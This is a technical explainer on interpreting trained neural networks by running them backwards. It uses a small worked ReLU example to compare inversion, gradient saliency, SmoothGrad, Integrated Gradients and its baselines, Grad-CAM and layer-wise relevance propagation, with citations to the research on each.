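# Running a trained neural network backwards to find the features behind its decisions

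## How a network computes and what running it backwards can mean

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers, adjusting them example by example until the function gives the desired answers, such as the right label for a photograph or a good move in a game. This method works on problems for which nobody can write down adequate rules, but it doesn't explain how the finished function reaches its answers. Reading the numbers one at a time helps little. *Inside the Mind of a Neural Network*, Educative's online lesson for beginners, explains that training spreads what a network learns across many of them, so the network can lose several units and still work.

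One proposed remedy is to run the trained network in reverse. An ordinary run goes from the input (the photograph) to the output (the label). A reverse run would start from the label, or from activity inside the network, and work back to the input, exposing the features the network used to recognise the object or pick the action. On this view, anyone who has those features can understand the model rationally, meaning that they know what its decisions depend on well enough to predict, correct and assess them.

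Two early statements of the idea come from teaching and popular writing. In the Google research post *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) proposed to "turn the network upside down" to check whether it had learned the right features. When they generated images that one network would classify as dumbbells, the dumbbells had muscular arms attached. They suspected that the training photographs had never shown a dumbbell without a lifter. Tariq Rashid, who wrote a teaching book on building a neural network from scratch, made a bolder claim in the blog post *Inside the Mind of a Neural Network* (2016). Rashid fed the label "0" into the output end of a digit-reading network, got a roundish image at the input end, and concluded that "we have actually understood what the neural network has learned" about that digit.

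### A network small enough to check by hand

A network consists of units arranged in layers. The input layer holds the raw data, the output layer holds the answer, and the layers in between are called hidden layers. Each unit after the input layer multiplies each number from the previous layer by a constant called a weight, adds up the products and another constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed activation function. According to *Neural Networks I* (Gardos, 2026), a set of Boston University course slides, the most popular activation function today is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The computation from input to output is called the forward pass.

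In image networks like those Mordvintsev and colleagues used, which have 10 to 30 layers, early units respond roughly to edges and corners, middle units to shapes such as a door or a leaf, and the last units to entire buildings or trees. An internal feature is a unit, or a combination of units, that responds to some pattern. An input feature is a part or measurable property of the input itself, such as a pixel, a word or the shape of an ear.

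Two inputs, two hidden units and one output are enough to show most of the difficulties:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2),  h2 = ReLU(2·x1 − x2),  f = h1 + h2

The weights into h1 are 1 and 1, those into h2 are 2 and −1, and the biases are zero. For the input (2, 1) the totals are 2 + 1 = 3 and 4 − 1 = 3. Both are positive, ReLU leaves them alone, and the output is 6. The number f could be the score for a class such as "cat". Here are five forward passes:

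| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

### Why the output does not determine the input

The output 6 isn't enough to identify the input, because infinitely many inputs produce it, including those in the top three rows of the table. When both hidden units are positive, f = (x1 + x2) + (2·x1 − x2) = 3·x1, so x2 has no effect on the output. Every input with x1 = 2 and x2 anywhere from −2 to 4 therefore scores 6. So do some inputs where one hidden unit is zero, such as (1, 5) and (1, −4). Averaging two of these inputs may not give another that scores 6. For example, the midpoint of (1, 5) and (1, −4) is (1, 0.5), which scores 3. *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* (2019) contains a similar example, in which two inputs both give the output 1 and their midpoint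 gives 2.

That loss comes from the addition in the last step, but ReLU causes another one earlier. If the hidden values are (3, 3), we can recover the input, because x1 + x2 = 3 and 2·x1 − x2 = 3 have a single common solution, (2, 1). If they are (4, 0), we know that x1 + x2 = 4, but only that 2·x1 − x2 was zero or less, so the input could be (1, 3), (0, 4) or any other point on the same half-line.

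Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks*, worked this out for ReLU layers of any size. Each positive unit gives an equation, and each unit at zero gives an inequality. If the positive units give as many independent equations as there are inputs, only one input matches. Otherwise the matching inputs usually form a region, which may be bounded or unbounded. They tested this on a handwritten-digit network with 784 input pixels and an unusually wide first hidden layer of 3,500 units. Test images that switched on fewer than about 720 of those units had unbounded sets of matching inputs. In another network, whose first layer had just 100 units, they altered the image of a 3 until it looked like a 6, and again until it looked like a 4, without changing any of the 100 values. Later layers receive only those values, so the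 network's output is the same for all three images.

A ReLU layer can avoid merging inputs if it is wide enough. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (2020) puts the minimum at twice as many units as inputs, so the small network would need four. Adding ReLU(−x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − 2·x1) would keep the negative totals that h1 and h2 set to zero, and (1, 3) and (0, 4) would then give different hidden values. But a classifier has to narrow somewhere, since a digit reader, for example, turns 784 pixels into ten scores. Exact reversal is still possible in the sense that one can compute the preimage, the set of all inputs that give a particular output. *An Analytical Approach to Compute the Exact Preimage of Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2022) does this by working back one layer at a time.

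Some researchers build networks to be reversible. Adigun and Kosko (2020), in *Bidirectional Backpropagation*, train a network in both directions at once so that it can produce a candidate input for an observed output. Behrmann and colleagues mention an image classifier that is exactly reversible up to its last layer, but its inverse is so unstable that a slight error in the internal values can cause a large error in the recovered image. Neither design helps with an ordinary network already trained in one direction.

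Language models are an important exception, at least in their internal activity. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) studied the standard transformer, the usual architecture for such models. They proved that with randomly drawn starting weights, two different prompts have zero probability of producing the same internal state at the last position, and that ordinary training preserves this property. They found no such collision in billions of comparisons on six models. Their algorithm, SipIt, recovers the exact prompt from the states that a layer produced at every position. It tries vocabulary items at the first position until one reproduces the recorded state, keeps that item, and goes on to the next position.

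The proof requires a finite set of possible prompts, so it applies to text but not to inputs that vary continuously. It also requires smooth activation functions, which rules out ReLU. In the small network, for example, the inputs (−1, −1) and (−2, −1) both give negative totals in both hidden units, so ReLU sends both to (0, 0), and slightly different weights would not separate them. Even in a language model, the prompt can be recovered only from the internal state, because many prompts can produce the same one-word answer.

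### Rashid's backward query

Rashid's procedure is one of the most literal ways to run a network backwards. The network classified 97.5% of 10,000 test digits correctly, and its units used the logistic sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The sigmoid has an inverse, the logit, ln(y / (1 − y)). To query the digit 0, Rashid sets the output unit for 0 to 0.99 and the other nine to 0.01, takes the logit of each, and sends the results back along the trained weights to the hidden layer. The logit is defined only between 0 and 1, and the numbers reaching the hidden layer may fall outside that range, so Rashid rescales them before taking the logit again, sending the signals back along the first layer's weights, and displaying the result as an image.

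Rashid interprets dark areas as places where ink strongly indicates the digit, light areas as places that must stay clear, and grey areas as places where ink makes no difference. The 7 and the 3 came out distinctly, while the 8 was mostly white space. Others had mixed results with the same code. In the forum thread *How is back query usefull in this situation to visualize learned representations?*, Stephano_Cotsoradis could make out a 5 and a 3 but got "complete mush" for a 4, and asked why multiplying by the transposed weights should return the previous layer's values.

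Transposing a table of weights swaps its rows and columns, which lets a signal travel the other way along the same connections. This should not be expected to recover the input, because undoing the multiplication requires the inverse, which only a square table can have. On the small network, leaving out the rescaling, an output of 6 goes back along weights of 1 and puts 6 on each hidden unit. From there x1 receives 1·6 + 2·6 = 18 and x2 receives 1·6 − 1·6 = 0. The result, (18, 0), does not reconstruct the input, since running it forward gives 54 instead of 6.

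The backward query does reveal something about the weights, though. Raising x1 pushes the output up through both hidden units, whereas the two effects of x2 cancel. This matches the network's behavior at the input (2, 1) but not at (1, 3), where h2 is zero, the output is x1 + x2, and x2 counts for as much as x1. The backward query gives x2 zero in both cases because it uses no actual input and so cannot reflect which units a given input switches on. Rashid's images are best taken as pictures of the weights, in which the shape of a digit is often visible. Rashid does not report feeding them forward again to see which label they would get.

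### Four procedures under one name

Other procedures that go by the name of reversal have a firmer footing, and they differ in where they start and what they return.

We can also send a signal back for a single input. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) ran a photograph forward through a network, then made one backward pass to obtain the gradient, which lists how fast a class score changes as each pixel value changes. The gradient is specific to that photograph because the forward pass determines which units are on. For the small network, the rates at (2, 1) are 3 for x1 and 0 for x2. At (1, 3) they are 1 and 1, which corrects the mistake of the backward query.

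Simonyan and colleagues used a different method in the same paper to search for an input that excites a unit. They kept the weights fixed, started from a blank image and changed it step by step to raise the score of one class, with a penalty on large pixel values. The resulting image represents the class in general rather than any particular photograph. The dumbbells with arms came from a search like this. In the small network, f grows without limit as x1 grows, so the search needs a penalty. If we subtract half the squared length of the input from f, the input that maximizes the result is (3, 0).

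Reconstruction starts from internal activity that a real input produced. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi took the 1,000 numbers that an image network computes just before its final probabilities and looked for images that would yield nearly the same numbers. Starting from different random noise, they found five different images that were practically equivalent to the network. They used reconstruction to show what information the output preserves, and distinguished this aim from that of backward-signal methods, which look at how an output arose.

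Finally, one can trace a decision through internal features without producing an image. For the input (2, 1), the small network outputs 6, and h1 and h2 each contribute 3. Ablating h2, meaning setting it to zero, lowers the output to 3, which confirms that the output depended on h2.

### Present, encoded, relied upon

A reconstruction may show that a hidden layer retains a bird's colour without showing whether the colour affected the label. A feature can be present in the input, encoded in the network's internal activity, or used to produce the output. It is encoded if someone could work it out from the activity, and it is used if changing only that feature would change the output.

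At the point (2, 1), the input x2 is present, with the value 1, and the hidden layer encodes it perfectly, since (2·h1 − h2) / 3 = 1. Yet changing x2 to 0 or 3 leaves the output at 6, because whatever x2 adds to h1 it subtracts from h2. The output therefore does not rely on x2, even though it relies on both hidden units and both respond to x2.

The same gap appears in language model research that uses probes, small classifiers trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal activity. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that networks can encode linguistic properties that their task does not require. A successful probe may also have detected a different property from the intended one. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses probes for the truth of a statement that did badly on negated sentences, and infers that they had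 probably detected something that merely correlates with truth. Some of a probe's accuracy may also come from what the probe itself learns during training. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, cites an experiment by Voita and Titov in which probes scored 97.5% on a real linguistic task and 91.9% on a control task with arbitrary labels.

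In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar and colleagues therefore removed a property from the model's internal activity and measured how its behaviour changed. They concluded that how well a probe can extract a property does not correlate with how much the task depends on it. If the whole prompt can be recovered from the internal state, as the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies, then so can every typing error in it. Finding that a feature is encoded does not show whether the answer would change without it.

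The search showed that arms go along with a high dumbbell score, but not whether the network relied on the arm in a given photograph. Testing that would require removing the arm and running the photograph through again, which Mordvintsev and colleagues do not report doing. Even then, the result would hold only for that photograph and that change. In the small network, for example, starting from (2, 1), the output does not change while x2 stays between −2 and 4, but at x2 = 5 the second hidden unit is zero and the output rises to 7. Starting from (1, 3), raising x2 by 1 raises the output from 4 to 5.

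## Following the gradient from the decision back to the input

Backpropagation, the algorithm used in training to work out how to adjust the weights, can compute the whole gradient in a single backward pass. Another way to find out how much a pixel matters is to change it slightly and run the network again, but a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and each would need its own forward pass.

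### From the class score to a heat map

Backpropagation starts at the class score, whose rate of change with respect to itself is 1, and moves back one layer at a time. To find the score's rate of change with respect to a unit, it multiplies the rate for each later unit that the unit feeds by the connecting weight, then adds up the products. At a ReLU, the rate passes through unchanged if the unit's total was positive in the forward pass, and becomes zero if the total was negative, because a tiny change would leave the unit's output at zero.

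In the small network, h1 and h2 both add directly to f, so each has a rate of 1. At (2, 1) both gates are open. The rate for x1 is 1·1 + 2·1 = 3 and the rate for x2 is 1·1 + (−1)·1 = 0, so the gradient is (3, 0).

Image classifiers also contain convolutional and max-pooling layers. A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights, the kernel, at every position of the image, producing a grid of results called a feature map. A max-pooling layer shrinks a feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small patch. Simonyan and colleagues describe how the signal travels backward through both. A convolutional layer convolves the signal with the flipped kernel, and a max-pooling layer sends it only to the position that held the largest value in each patch.

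A colour pixel has three numbers, so it has three rates. Simonyan and colleagues used the largest of the three, ignoring sign, as the pixel's brightness in the heat map. They reasoned that for images very close to a given photograph, the score is approximately a weighted sum of the pixel values, with the gradient as the weights. A small change to a bright pixel would therefore alter the score a lot, and they expected such pixels to lie on the object.

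Simonyan and colleagues tested their maps in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, in which a program has to draw a box around the object. They sampled the object's colours from the pixels in the brightest 5% of the map and the background's from those in the dimmest 30%, and a segmentation program then extended the object region by colour. With five guesses per image, their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on object locations while their network was not. So the maps carry information about where objects are. But a map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, which is why they added the colour step, and a well-placed box doesn't show that the network relied on everything inside it.

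### Sensitivity and contribution

The gradient measures sensitivity, or how much the score changes when an input changes slightly. It doesn't divide the score among the inputs. If the score were a weighted sum, w1·x1 + w2·x2, each input's natural contribution would be its weight times its value. Gradient times input extends this to networks by using the gradient in place of the weights. At (2, 1), where the gradient is (3, 0), x1 contributes 2·3 = 6 and x2 contributes 1·0 = 0.

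As before, x2 feeds both hidden units but its effects cancel. So a contribution of zero can mean either that an input has no connection to the output or that its effects cancel. At (1, 3), h2 is off, so nothing cancels x2's effect through h1, and the contributions are (1, 3).

In both cases the contributions add up to the output, but only because the small network has no biases. If h1 had a bias of 1, the output at (2, 1) would be 7 and the contributions would still be (6, 0), leaving 1 unassigned. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, describes a variant named FullGrad that adds the biases' share as separate terms.

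Multiplying the gradient by the input also changes the map in ways unrelated to the network. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, point out that if black has the value 0, a black ball on a white background can never be highlighted, even when the classifier recognised the ball. A sharp edge in the photograph may also produce a sharp edge in the product when the gradient has none. The gradient itself is negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark one, so they got clearer maps of ordinary photographs by discarding the sign.

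Sensitivity and contribution can also differ in practice. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a small ReLU network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that are the classic example of chaos in weather science. Because the equations are known, they could calculate the system's true sensitivities and contributions and compare them with the network's. The methods gave different results because they measured different quantities. The network's values could also be furthest from the true values where its forecasts were best. Since the gradient is exact for the network, this mismatch means that accurate forecasts are not enough to show that a network has learned the right physical relationships.

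### Saturation and noise

The gradient for an input can be zero even when that input caused the whole change in the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat, so at x = 2 both the gradient and gradient times input are zero. This is called saturation, and it also happens in image classifiers. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) brightened a photograph step by step from black and recorded the score that the network Inception V4 gave the correct class. The score rose early and then barely changed, so the gradient at full brightness misses most of the rise.

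The gradient can also change abruptly between nearly identical inputs. In the small network, (1, 1.9) scores 3 and has the gradient (3, 0), while (1, 2.1) scores 3.1 and has the gradient (1, 1), because h2 switches off in between. Smilkov and colleagues looked for the same effect in a large classifier by gradually changing a photograph into a copy with noise too faint to see. The gradient values for a single pixel fluctuated widely along the way, although the network classified every image correctly. The researchers suggested that these fluctuations cause the speckling often seen in heat maps of raw gradients.

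Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image many times and averages the resulting gradients:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ gradient(x + noise)

In the small network, noisy copies of (1, 2) fall equally often on either side of the line where h2 switches off, so their average gradient approaches (2, 0.5), which is not the gradient at any single input. Smilkov and colleagues got the best pictures with noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range and saw little change beyond 50 copies. In a random sample of 200 images, they judged the smoothed maps more coherent than raw gradients, but they judged by eye because they had no correct map to compare with. They also acknowledged that scattered pixels might be central to how a network decides, in which case smoothing would remove true information.

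Sarpong and Commey prove that SmoothGrad's average gradient is the exact gradient of a different function, the network's score averaged over noisy copies of the input. *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) disputes that SmoothGrad smooths anything and describes it as roughly the plain gradient plus terms from higher derivatives. For a smooth function the two descriptions agree, because averaging produces those terms. In a ReLU network, however, the higher derivatives are zero everywhere except at the switching points, so the series would give no change at (1, 1.9), where averaging does change the gradient. Sarpong and Commey's account fits better there. It also implies that a SmoothGrad map describes a blurred version of the model. Averaging doesn't fix saturation, because if the score is flat all around the input, the average gradient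 is also zero.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with saturation by adding up gradients along the whole way from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x. For input feature i, Integrated Gradients is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

where F is the score and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In words, average the gradient along the straight line between the two, then multiply by how far the feature moved. In the saturation example the gradient is 1 for the first half of the way from 0 to 2 and zero for the rest. The average is ½, the distance is 2, and x receives the full contribution of 1.

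The contributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the two scores. This property, called completeness, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. A computer approximates the integral with a sum, usually over 20 to 300 points, and completeness provides a check on that approximation. If the contributions don't add up to the difference in scores, the sum needs more points.

Integrated Gradients depends only on the function a network computes, so two differently built networks with identical outputs get identical contributions. Some relevance rules do not guarantee this. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples to the original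 uniqueness claims. It supplies four new sets of conditions, each of which singles out the method within a class of rivals. These theorems concern how to divide the difference in output between the input and an already chosen baseline.

The best early evidence that the method is useful came from chemistry. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicted whether a molecule would act on a given target, and noticed that several atoms received identical contributions despite having different neighbours. They then found a flaw in the network's design. It did not fully combine the features of atoms and atom pairs, so atoms of the same type with the same kinds of bonds always counted equally. In another test, on a network that sorted questions by the type of answer they need, the name "charles" appeared as a trigger for yes-or-no questions. This finding is weaker because confirming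 it would require changing the name and running the question again.

Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address interactions between features or the logic of the network. For example, the contributions (6, 0) for the small network do not show that x2 has two effects that cancel.

### Choosing a baseline

Suppose we explain the output at (2, 1) from the baseline (0, 0). Both hidden units are on along the whole line, so the gradient stays at (3, 0) and the contributions are (6, 0). From the baseline (0, 4), the line is (2α, 4 − 3α), and the total input to h2 is 7α − 4. That unit is off for the first 4/7 of the line, where the gradient is (1, 1), and on for the remaining 3/7, where the gradient is (3, 0). The average gradient for x1 is 13/7, and multiplying it by the change of 2 in x1 gives a contribution of about 3.71. For x2, the average gradient is 4/7 and the change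 is −3, so the contribution is about −1.71. The contributions sum to 2, the difference between the scores 6 and 4. With only four points along the line, the result would be (4, −1.5), and we could detect the error because the sum would be 2.5 instead of 2.

| Baseline | Route to (2, 1) | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | straight line | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| (0, 1) | straight line | 5 | 0 | 5 |
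| (0, 4) | straight line | 3.71 | −1.71 | 2 |
| (0, 4) | change x1, then x2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 4) | change x2, then x1 | 5 | −3 | 2 |

Every row satisfies completeness. Even with the baseline fixed at (0, 4), the division depends on the route, so completeness alone can't show that a division is right.

With the baseline (0, 1), x2 gets a contribution of zero however the network uses it, because its value is the same in the baseline and the input. Sturmfels and colleagues found the same problem in images, where a black baseline gives the black parts of a killer whale no contribution. They also imagine a medical model that includes blood sugar, with zero as the baseline. A patient with zero blood sugar would be in mortal danger, yet blood sugar would get no share of the predicted risk.

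The alternative baselines also have drawbacks. A blurred copy of the photograph favours fine detail, because blurring hardly changes smooth areas. Random noise will match some pixels by chance and hide them. Averaging over many baselines, such as other photographs from the training data, avoids such chance matches, but someone still has to choose the baselines.

Sundararajan and colleagues defend the baseline by arguing that people assign blame in the same way, comparing an outcome with what would have happened without the supposed cause. Sarpong and Commey go further and call dependence on the baseline correct behaviour, provided that researchers state which baseline they used and don't present the result as the only possible one. On this view, (6, 0) and (3.71, −1.71) are both right, because (6, 0) explains why the score is 6 rather than 0 and (3.71, −1.71) explains why (2, 1) scores 2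 more than (0, 4).

The defence works well when the baseline matches a question someone has. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) explains the classification of tumour slides by comparing them with patches from slides without tumours, which suits a pathologist who wants to know how the two differ. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark built from molecular networks with known workings, uses an all-zero baseline after establishing that each of its 14 networks detects no pattern in that input. But few people want the classification of a goldfinch photograph explained by comparison with a black image. The defence also does not address the path from the baseline to the input. As Sarpong and Commey note, the straight line from an all-zero baseline can pass through inputs unlike any in the training data, where training has not constrained the gradients.

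### Grad-CAM

The methods so far give a value to each pixel, although people usually ask about larger parts, such as a face or a wheel. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, therefore end the backward pass before it reaches the image. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the photograph forward and keep the feature maps A¹, A², … of the last convolutional layer. In VGG-16, a widely used classifier, each is a grid of 14 by 14 values.
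2. Send the gradient of the class score y back to these maps and stop.
3. Average the gradient over all Z positions of each map k to get a single weight, α_k = (1/Z) · Σ_ij ∂y/∂A^k_ij.
4. Multiply each map by its weight, add the maps up position by position and set negative totals to zero: L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k·A^k).
5. Enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the photograph and lay it over the photograph as a heat map.

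Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because its units respond to features such as object parts and still retain information about position, which is lost in the fully connected layers that follow. The zeroing in step 4 removes locations that count against the class.

The map is coarse. VGG-16 takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell of the grid covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels, and enlarging the grid makes the map smoother without adding information. In the Grad-CAM paper's example of a tiger cat, the map finds the cat but can't show whether the stripes or the ears led to that label. To recover this detail, the paper multiplies the map by guided backpropagation, a modified gradient that also drops negative signals on the way back. The combination brings out stripes, ears and eyes, but guided backpropagation did badly in randomisation tests, so the added detail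 may come from the photograph more than from the network.

Moving to an earlier layer with a finer grid doesn't help much either. *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* (2023) measured how far the class score dropped when the network received only the highlighted parts of an image. For Grad-CAM, the average drop grew from 44.5% at the deepest of three layers to 83.8% at the shallowest.

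Step 3 also loses information. Suppose a feature map has two positions, with the value 1 on the left and 3 on the right, and the class score is twice the left value and ignores the right. The gradients are 2 and 0, which average to 1, so Grad-CAM scores the positions 1 and 3 and highlights the one that had no effect. Multiplying each value by its own gradient would give 2 and 0. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) proposes this correction and proves that, for any convolutional network ending in one fully connected layer, it reflects the positions the network used. In the paper's comparisons, Grad-CAM often highlighted bigger and rounder areas than the corrected method did. Networks that average each feature map before a final weighted sum don't have this problem, because their gradient is the same at every position of a map.

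A coarse map may still be enough to expose a shortcut. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, and it scored only 82% on a more balanced test set. The heat maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added male nurses and female doctors, keeping the number of pictures the same, accuracy rose to 90%. The improvement supports the idea that the classifier had used gender as a shortcut, though balancing the pictures might have helped even if the maps had highlighted something else.

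Another of their experiments shows how easy it is to misread a map. They altered a photograph of a dog and a cat imperceptibly until the network gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99%. The Grad-CAM maps for "dog" and "cat" still highlighted the animals, which Selvaraju and colleagues took as a sign of robustness. But a Grad-CAM map locates the features that favour a given class, whether or not the network chose that class, so these maps can't explain why it chose "airliner".

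### Where these methods are in use

Grad-CAM is now the usual choice in medical imaging. Of 32 studies of three-dimensional scans in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, 21 used Grad-CAM or a closely related method, while four used Integrated Gradients or plain gradient maps. Grad-CAM accounts for 36 of the 76 uses of explanation methods counted in *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, and *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* found it in 31 of 127 studies. Many medical studies include no explanation. In *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, only 40 of 213 studies included one.

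Much of this popularity comes from convenience. *Segmentation-Free 3D Deep Learning for CT-Based Chronic Rhinosinusitis Classification* notes that Grad-CAM works on existing convolutional classifiers without changes to their design. Researchers mostly use it to check whether the highlighted area coincides with the disease or with something irrelevant, such as the border of the scan. The same paper warns that maps can differ substantially between networks trained for the same task. Small lesions are particularly difficult because the grid is coarse, and *Comparative evaluation of explainable vision models for bone tumour detection on radiographs* lists small features among Grad-CAM's weaknesses.

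Integrated Gradients is more common where each input has its own meaning, as with atoms, words and electrodes. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) uses it to rank the electrodes behind a network's detection of depression from brain recordings, and tries both a zero baseline and a noise baseline to see whether the ranking holds. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) calls the method a gold standard but lists speckled maps and reliance on a single baseline as problems to fix. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) cites more than a dozen earlier variants with different baselines, paths or weightings, and proposes another.

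Plain gradients and SmoothGrad are still used mainly as components of other tools. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) looked for which parts of which training photographs had led to a given prediction. They computed a score for each training photograph's influence, took the gradient of that score with respect to the photograph's pixels, and smoothed it over 50 copies with 10% noise. When a training photograph contained both a person and a dog, the resulting map highlighted the person if the test image showed a person and the dog if it showed a dog. For large language models, Sarpong and Commey consider attribution largely an open problem, partly because gradients are demanding to compute and partly because it isn't clear whether the unit to explain should be a word fragment, a phrase or a whole document.

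## Dividing a decision among the inputs, layer by layer

Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM all average or weight the true gradient. A second family of methods replaces the derivative at each layer of the backward pass with another rule for how much signal goes to each unit below. The resulting heat maps usually look cleaner than those from raw gradients, but researchers have argued since at least 2018 about whether they describe the network correctly.

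### Three ways back through a ReLU

In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a deconvolutional network to show which pattern in a photograph had activated a given internal unit. The network sends the unit's activity back towards the pixels through the same weights and sets negative signals to zero at every ReLU. Ordinary backpropagation blocks signals only at ReLUs that were off in the forward pass. Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg and colleagues proposed in 2014, blocks signals in both cases.

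Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) put the three rules into one notation in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. Here, y is the unit's total in the forward pass and R is the signal that reaches it from above. The last two columns show each rule applied to the small network, first for its output f and then for a second class score, h1 − h2, computed from the same hidden units.

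| Method | R continues if | f at (1, 3) | h1 − h2 at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | y > 0 | (1, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| Deconvolutional network | R > 0 | (3, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Guided backpropagation | y > 0 and R > 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

Around (2, 1), the second score equals 2·x2 − x1, so raising x1 lowers the score, and the gradient for x1 is negative. The other two methods discard the negative signal that reaches h2 and give x1 a positive value. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) explains that this is meant to keep the pixels that helped to activate the unit. But x1 raises this score by one route and lowers it more by another, so a rule that follows only the first route can get the sign of the net effect wrong.

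For f, the deconvolutional network gives (3, 0) at every input. Apart from scale, this matches Rashid's backward query, which also ignores which units were on. In an image classifier, the max-pooling layers supply some of that information because they send the signal back only to the positions that held the largest values.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts from the class score itself rather than its rate of change. It divides the score among the units in the layer below, divides each unit's share among the units below that, and continues until the pixels hold all of it. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, give the basic rule as

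R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j

Here R_j is the relevance of unit j, and z_ij is the contribution of the lower unit i to j's total, usually i's value times the connecting weight. For each j the fractions add up to 1, so the layer below receives all of j's relevance. This property, called conservation, makes the relevances of the inputs add up to the class score, apart from any share that biases absorb.

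At (2, 1), f is 6 and each hidden unit receives a relevance of 3. x1 contributes 2 to h1 and x2 contributes 1, so h1's relevance splits into 2 and 1. Their contributions to h2 are 4 and −1, which also add up to 3, so h2's relevance splits into 4 and −1. In total, x1 gets 6 and x2 gets 0, the same as gradient times input. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) cites proofs that the basic rule and gradient times input always agree in networks built from linear layers, ReLU and max-pooling. The basic rule therefore adds nothing for such networks, and LRP is interesting for its variants.

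The epsilon rule deals with units whose positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, where dividing by the total could produce enormous shares. It moves the denominator away from zero:

R_i = Σ_j z_ij / (Σ_k z_kj + ε · sign(Σ_k z_kj)) · R_j

The added ε absorbs some relevance, which can make the map sparser and less noisy, according to *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023). With ε = 1 in the lower layer of the small network, the denominators rise from 3 to 4 and the result is (4.5, 0), so 1.5 of the original 6 is lost. In practice ε may be much smaller; *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses 0.001.

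The alpha-beta rule treats positive contributions z⁺ and negative contributions z⁻ separately:

R_i = Σ_j (α · z⁺_ij / Σ_k z⁺_kj − β · z⁻_ij / Σ_k z⁻_kj) · R_j,  with α − β = 1

With α = 1 and β = 0, only positive contributions count. The relevance of h1 still splits into 2 and 1, but all 3 from h2 now go to x1, so the result is (5, 1). With α = 2 and β = 1, h2 would give 6 to x1 and −3 to x2. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) reports that this setting produces sharp heat maps. However, the setting conserves relevance only at units with both positive and negative contributions. Since h1 has no negative ones, it would pass on 6 instead of 3.

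Both (6, 0) and (5, 1) add up to the score, so conservation, like completeness, doesn't determine which division is right. The zero is the net effect of x2, whereas the positive-only rule counts the support that x2 gives to h1 and omits the equal amount that x2 takes away from h2. Many users combine rules. Some of the CLEVR-XAI study's tests, for example, used the epsilon rule in the last layers and the positive-only rule in the convolutional layers.

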